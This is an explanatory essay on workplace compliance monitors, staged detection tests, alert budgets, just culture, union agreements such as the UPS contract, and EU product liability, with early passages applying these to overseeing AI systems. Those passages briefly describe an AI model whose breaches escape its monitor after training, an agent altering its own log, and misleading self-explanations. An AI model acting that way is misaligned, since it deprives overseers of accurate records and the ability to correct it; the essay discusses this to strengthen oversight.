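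Restaurant staff stole less once software monitored them for theft, presumably because they could lose their jobs, but an AI system has no wages to lose. Its developer can retrain it, and a deployer can restrict it or switch it off, but a reprimand after one task will not change how a model does the next if it does not learn between tasks. Deterrence works better on the companies involved, since a fine or a lawsuit gives them a reason to fix the system.

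Adaptation can happen without fear of punishment. Truck drivers learned to "drive softer". If a developer trains a model to get fewer alerts, the training can produce a model that breaks fewer rules or one whose breaches the monitor fails to detect, and both would have the same clean record. The change also reaches every copy of the model at once, whereas each driver has to learn to adapt separately. So the advice to measure a monitor's success with something other than its own alerts applies at least as strongly to AI, but the second measure helps only if the developer also keeps it out of the training.

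A worker who breaks a rule can fairly take some of the blame, but an AI system's share has to go to somebody else, as it did with the mock jurors. An overseer is an obvious choice, particularly one whose job description includes responsibility for every output.

A van driver can lose a bonus or a job over a false alarm, so the driver needs a hearing before the employer acts. A deployer that suspects an AI system can stop it first and investigate afterwards, and the law gives the system no right to object. The deployer can therefore set a lower threshold for alerts than would be fair to a worker, although too many false alarms would still wear out the reviewers. An AI system may explain what it did, but a reviewer should check the explanation against other evidence because explanations can easily mislead. The right to be heard belongs to the people affected by the system's decisions.

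The lesson about logs applies here almost unchanged. Amazon's drivers could not get the footage behind their scores, and a reviewer whose employer blames them for an AI system's mistake may not be able to get the records either. Even a full archive may not help the reviewer. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. An entry that reads "approved, 14:02" proves that somebody clicked a button, but not what was on the screen or whether there was time to read it. Unlike most truck drivers, an AI agent with broad access to a company's computers may also be able to alter its own log.

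People injured by a defective AI product may soon find it easier to get evidence. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption. The directive covers compensation for defective products, so it would not help a reviewer challenge a dismissal.

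The volume of decisions to review is a more serious problem with AI than with most human workers. A reviewer who approves three hundred proposals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer will see a mistake about once every three working days. Those are roughly the conditions in which radiologists and baggage screeners miss the most. A supervisor with a crew of twenty never faces that many decisions, but a company can add more AI agents without adding reviewers.

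A reviewer may notice a harmful action only after the AI system has completed it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that oversight that only reacts to problems has structural limits when agents act on their own, and proposes that people set limits in advance on what agents can do. Gaube and colleagues also think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for groups of interacting AI systems. But a deployer can make an AI agent wait for approval before it deletes a database, whereas a camera cannot stop a scaffolder while the supervisor looks at the picture. This advantage over supervising people disappears if the agent asks for approval so often that the reviewer stops reading the requests.

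Judging an AI system's work can take much more skill than checking for hard hats. Any supervisor can recognise a bare head, but an AI system may write a contract or a long program that few people in the company could have written. Bainbridge's warning is more relevant here, because it concerns operators who have to judge a computer that makes better decisions than they do. Green goes further and argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is plausible for bail, where nobody can check the answer when the decision is made, but not for all work. Looking up the court cases cited in a legal brief, for example, takes much less time than writing the brief. Gaube and colleagues point out that reviewers can also lose the ability to judge, because relying on AI gives them less practice.

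### When another machine does the watching

Because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce, developers also use automated tools to monitor these systems. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that alerts overseers when an important measure goes out of bounds. They provide a template in which organisations record how such tools might fail, for instance by delivering data late, and they warn that attackers may target the oversight arrangements too. Monitors might also draw on interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an interpretability team.

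A person still has to decide what to do with the results, so the earlier formula for a detector and a reviewer applies. If such a monitor flagged 60% of a model's harmful actions, and staff dealt with every alert but checked nothing else, the other 40% would go through. Staff would also find an alert based on a model's internal activity harder to check than one about a bare head, because they could not read that activity directly and might have only the model's outward behaviour to compare it with.

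## Ways to match responsibility to control

On the scaffolder's site, the safety manager controlled the threshold, but the supervisor was more likely to be blamed if the monitor missed something. An employer can correct such a mismatch by giving people more control over what they answer for, or by making those who have control answer for it. Both are difficult while nobody knows how often the monitor fails.

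### Measuring misses

The obvious way to find breaches that the detector missed is to check cases it passed. In the earlier example, 10,000 checks produced 293 alerts and left 9,707 cases without one. Suppose someone checks 300 of these, picked at random, and finds no breach. The 95% upper limit on the true breach rate is then about 3 divided by the sample size, or 1%, so the detector could still have missed about 97 breaches. Since it caught 95, the sample cannot rule out that it misses half of all breaches.

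Breaches are too rare among the unflagged cases for a sample of 300 to catch them reliably. If there are five misses, the sample has only about a one in seven chance of including one. The checker would need to look at about 4,400 pictures to have a 95% chance of coming across a breach, and might still overlook it, as radiologists and baggage screeners do with rare targets.

Staged breaches are much more informative. Someone breaks the rule on purpose, and a tester records whether an alert follows. If the detector catches 190 of 200 staged breaches, its miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. That range implies it missed roughly 3 to 9 real breaches in addition to the 95 it caught. The same test can show what people do with the alerts. If the supervisor acts on only 60 of the 190 alerts, a better detector won't help much.

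Airports have long tested their staff this way. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, and screeners who press the alarm button learn at once whether the threat was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79% of these tests. Those who were better at spotting fake threats also did better with real items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing.

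However, the scores overstated screeners' performance, because screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items. When Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate the fake images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, about a third looked unrealistic. A building site would have a similar problem. Nobody should stand unclipped at a roof edge to test a camera, so the tester has to use a dummy or a low platform, which may be easier or harder to detect than a real violation.

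Staged tests can also mislead an employer about individuals. About 100 fake threats per screener were enough for rough comparisons between groups, at least when the test was hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard when a score has consequences for the person, and to meet it, each screener had to see between 159 and 324 fake threats in half a year. In the last half-year they studied, more than four fifths of the screeners had seen too few to meet it. If an employer tested each supervisor with ten staged bare heads and punished the lowest scorer, that person's low score would mostly be due to bad luck.

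The airport data show that staged threats can measure detection, but not that they improve it. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners got better or because they came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no fake threat, and recommend keeping the covert tests.

### Alert budgets and an owner for the threshold

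Once an employer knows roughly how many breaches a detector misses at each threshold, it can compare that with the work each threshold creates. Suppose the 10,000 checks cover one week, an alert takes a minute to check, and each real breach takes another five minutes to deal with. The thresholds from the earlier example then require these hours of work:

| Threshold | Alerts per week | Reviewer's hours per week | Breaches the detector misses |
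|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 693 | about 20 | 1 |
| Middle | 293 | about 13 | 5 |
| High | about 130 | about 9 | 20 |

A supervisor with ten hours a week for alerts can handle them only at the high threshold. The middle threshold would catch 15 more breaches but take about four more hours of work. Choosing between them means weighing the cost of those hours against the risk of injuries, so the decision should belong to someone who controls both the threshold and the supervisor's hours. A safety manager who can change only the threshold would have to raise it to relieve an overworked supervisor, and the detector would then miss more breaches.

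The owner should record and explain each change, since that record can later be evidence of care. The owner should also tell alert recipients who will look for the extra violations the system misses.

The case for alert budgets rests mainly on this arithmetic and on the experiments with overloaded watchers, so it is weaker than the evidence for staged tests. A budget can also go wrong if the supervisor simply stops after ten hours, because the unopened alerts stay in the log and can later help prove what the company should have known. And naming an owner who cannot hire anyone or lower the threshold only creates another moral crumple zone.

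### Keeping coaching apart from discipline

Better measurement depends partly on people admitting that they missed something, which they are unlikely to do if they could lose their jobs for it. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason called for a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without fear but know that some conduct will still be punished. He rejected a policy of never blaming anyone, because a small share of unsafe acts are reckless or worse.

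To separate those from the rest, Reason proposed a series of questions, roughly as follows:

1. Did the person intend the harm?
2. Were they under the influence of drink or drugs?
3. Did they knowingly break a safety rule, and was that rule workable and easy to understand?
4. Would other people with the same training have done the same in that situation?
5. Do they have a history of unsafe acts?

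The fourth question, the substitution test, would probably protect a supervisor who missed one alert among hundreds while directing a crane, but not one who switched the alerts off to watch football.

In *Just Culture* (2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that it matters more who gets to draw the line between an honest mistake and negligence. The same act can look like either, depending on who is judging and how badly things turned out. Dekker would rather start by asking who was hurt, what they need, and who has to provide it. Who judges also matters when a compliance monitor is involved. If the manager who cancelled the supervisor's walks also applies Reason's questions, the supervisor will probably fail them, so someone from outside the site should apply them instead.

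A common objection is that just culture excuses too much. If a whole crew works unclipped, each member can say that the others would have done the same. Reason's third question, whether they knowingly broke a workable rule, partly answers this. But a manager who thinks of every breach as a fault in the system may never reach that question. The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made this complaint about hospitals in 2009, arguing that once a hospital has taught its staff to wash their hands and made it easy, those who habitually skip it should face penalties.

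The evidence that just culture works is mostly about reporting. After Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and largely free of punishment in 2001, the controllers filed more than 900 in a year, up from about 15. The increase doesn't prove that there were fewer dangerous incidents, but organisations need to know about problems to fix them. The truck study by Bell and colleagues supports coaching more directly, although it didn't compare coaching with punishment.

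Coaching and discipline are hard to keep separate with a monitor because coaches and managers often use the same log. A workable rule might be to send alerts to a coach first and start a disciplinary process only for repeated or knowing breaches, with someone other than the coach reviewing the video. But a US employer can't promise unlimited coaching, because the misconduct defence requires it to enforce its rules.

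### Giving workers a say

Workers have more reason to believe such a promise if they can enforce it. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement to use technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree about a camera, a conciliation committee decides. In the United States, workers usually need a union to enforce such a promise.

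The *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), the contract between UPS and the Teamsters that runs until July 2028, shows what a union can obtain. It requires UPS to notify the union of significant technological changes and discuss their effects. UPS may not discipline employees based solely on GPS or similar tracking, whereas the previous contract prohibited only dismissal on that basis. If a driver-facing camera can record, UPS must disable that function and show the union evidence that it has. Drivers need this evidence because they cannot tell from the outside whether a camera is off.

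Sensors that detect distraction can still sound an alert in the cab, but UPS cannot use them to discipline drivers, or to coach drivers who have qualified. This protects drivers from their managers but also deprives them of some help. In the study by Bell and colleagues, coaching did more than a warning light alone, though that light reacted to harsh manoeuvres, not distraction. Still, the contract may have given up coaching, the more effective part of the system, because the union did not trust UPS to use the sensors only for that purpose.

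The contract's ban on discipline based solely on tracking has an exception for dishonesty, which it defines as an intention to defraud the company. The Teamsters' summary for members, *UPS National Master TA Highlights* (2023), leaves out this exception. The exception could turn out to be large. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Technology & Discipline* complains that UPS has fired drivers for "dishonesty" over common shortcuts, such as recording an attempted delivery for a package they had missed.

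The sides also disagree about what counts as a camera. According to Teamsters for a Democratic Union, the sensors' maker has confirmed that they record no audio or video. World Socialist Web Site (2025) replies that they are still cameras, even if no one can view or store the images. A contract that specifies what a device may do with information about a driver will probably last longer than one that bans a device by name.

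Bargaining also leaves people out. Cyclists and other road users have an interest in how UPS monitors its drivers, but they don't take part in the negotiations.

### Making the cheapest avoider pay

Agreements with workers and well-chosen thresholds give the vendor little reason to improve a detector. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply pay for it. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

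Suppose a detector misses harness hooks in dim light. The vendor could fix the problem at all 100 sites that use the detector by retraining it for €40,000, while lamps would cost each site €2,000, or €200,000 in total. The vendor is therefore the cheapest avoider. But if a camera has mud on its lens, the site can wipe it off in a minute, and the vendor may not know about it.

A scaffolder can often prevent his own head injury more easily than anyone else, because putting on a hard hat takes seconds. But a scaffolder who took his hat off already had the strongest possible reason to keep it on, so making him bear more of the cost of the injury would probably prevent very little. It makes more sense to put that cost on a company that will respond to it.

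Contracts often put the cost of errors on someone other than the company that controls the system. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, for example at a year's fees. If a site pays €12,000 a year and a missed harness leads to an accident that costs €600,000, the vendor pays at most 2%. Retraining the detector for €40,000 would prevent the €600,000 loss but save the vendor only €12,000, so the vendor has little financial reason to retrain it, apart from protecting its reputation. JPMorgan similarly leaves clients to bear the losses that its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

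The EU's revised Product Liability Directive limits the effect of such contracts. Under its text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defect even without being at fault. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Several of the directive's rules fit compliance monitors well:

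- If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, a court must consider its failure to do so when it decides whether the product is defective.
- Foreseeable use includes what people do when they lose concentration, so a vendor may have to allow for a complacent supervisor.
- A warning in the manual does not make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A third party's failure to act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but the injured person's own fault can.

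Whether a detector is defective depends on how much safety the public is entitled to expect. A single miss would not prove a defect, because nobody can expect a detector to catch everything. Results from staged tests could therefore become important evidence, especially if the miss rate was much higher than the vendor advertised.

The directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability on their own. It therefore helps a worker whom a detector fails to protect much more than one whom a detector falsely accuses. It also doesn't change the cap on what the vendor owes the employer. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so many detectors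 already in use will stay under the old rules.

National product liability laws are not all ready. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December. The European Commission had also proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025. In a debate that October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for them back, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

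### The case for leaving liability with the deployer

There are still good reasons to keep most of the liability with the deployer. The employer decides where the cameras point, sets the threshold within the vendor's range, and pays the people who answer the alerts. It also sees the accidents, while the vendor learns of them only if a customer reports them. If an employer could pass the whole cost to the vendor when the system misses a roofer without a harness, it would have less reason to keep a supervisor on the roof, and the roofers would be worse off.

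US workplace law already takes this view. According to Morgan Lewis, an employer cannot credibly argue that the absence of an alert relieved it of responsibility. This also helps injured workers, who know whom to pursue and do not have to find out which line of code failed. A large employer can negotiate with its vendor over who finally pays.

Small employers usually have little control over the monitoring systems they use. A roofing firm with twelve staff, for example, has to accept the vendor's standard terms and cannot retrain the detector. Making the firm fully liable for errors that only the vendor could have prevented would give it a reason to stop using the monitor but no way to improve it.

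A reasonable compromise would leave the employer liable to its workers but let it recover damages from the vendor when the detector does worse than the vendor promised. The contract could set a maximum miss rate, specify how staged tests will measure it, and lift the cap on the vendor's liability if the detector fails those tests. The promise would have to specify conditions such as distance and light, because otherwise each side would blame the other's cameras for the misses.

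### One missed harness and one false phone alert

Suppose a roofer in Germany is working at an open edge without a harness. A detector that the vendor first sold in 2027 raises no alert, and she falls. If the employer had tested the detector by staging breaches with a dummy at that edge, it might have learned that the detector misses a quarter of them when the sun is low. Whoever was in charge of the alert threshold would then have had to lower it and pay for the extra hours of work, or send someone to check that part of the roof in person.

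Asking Reason's questions might show that the nearest anchor was out of reach and that most roofers would have worked unclipped there. If so, disciplining the roofer would not protect the next person. A works council could have raised the problem earlier, since roofers know where the anchors are and where the sun gets in the way. The roofer could also claim against the vendor if the detector was defective and an alert would have prevented the fall. The supervisor's failure to walk the roof would not reduce what the vendor owes her, though the roofer's own negligence might.

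Suppose a van camera reports a driver for holding a phone when he was holding a glasses case. Staged breaches would not have revealed this weakness, because they only test whether the camera misses violations. To find it, the deployer would have to ask drivers to hold harmless objects in front of the camera and check a random sample of real alerts. Its alert budget should include a minute to watch each clip before the alert affects a driver's score.

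If a coach watches the clip first, the coach can catch the mistake before the driver is penalized. If nobody does, a clause like the one at UPS would stop a manager from disciplining the driver based on the sensor alone, and a right of appeal might restore his score. Product liability would not cover his lost bonus, because it is a purely economic loss. The deployer should therefore repay the bonus. It holds the footage, so it can avoid the mistake far more easily than the driver can disprove it.
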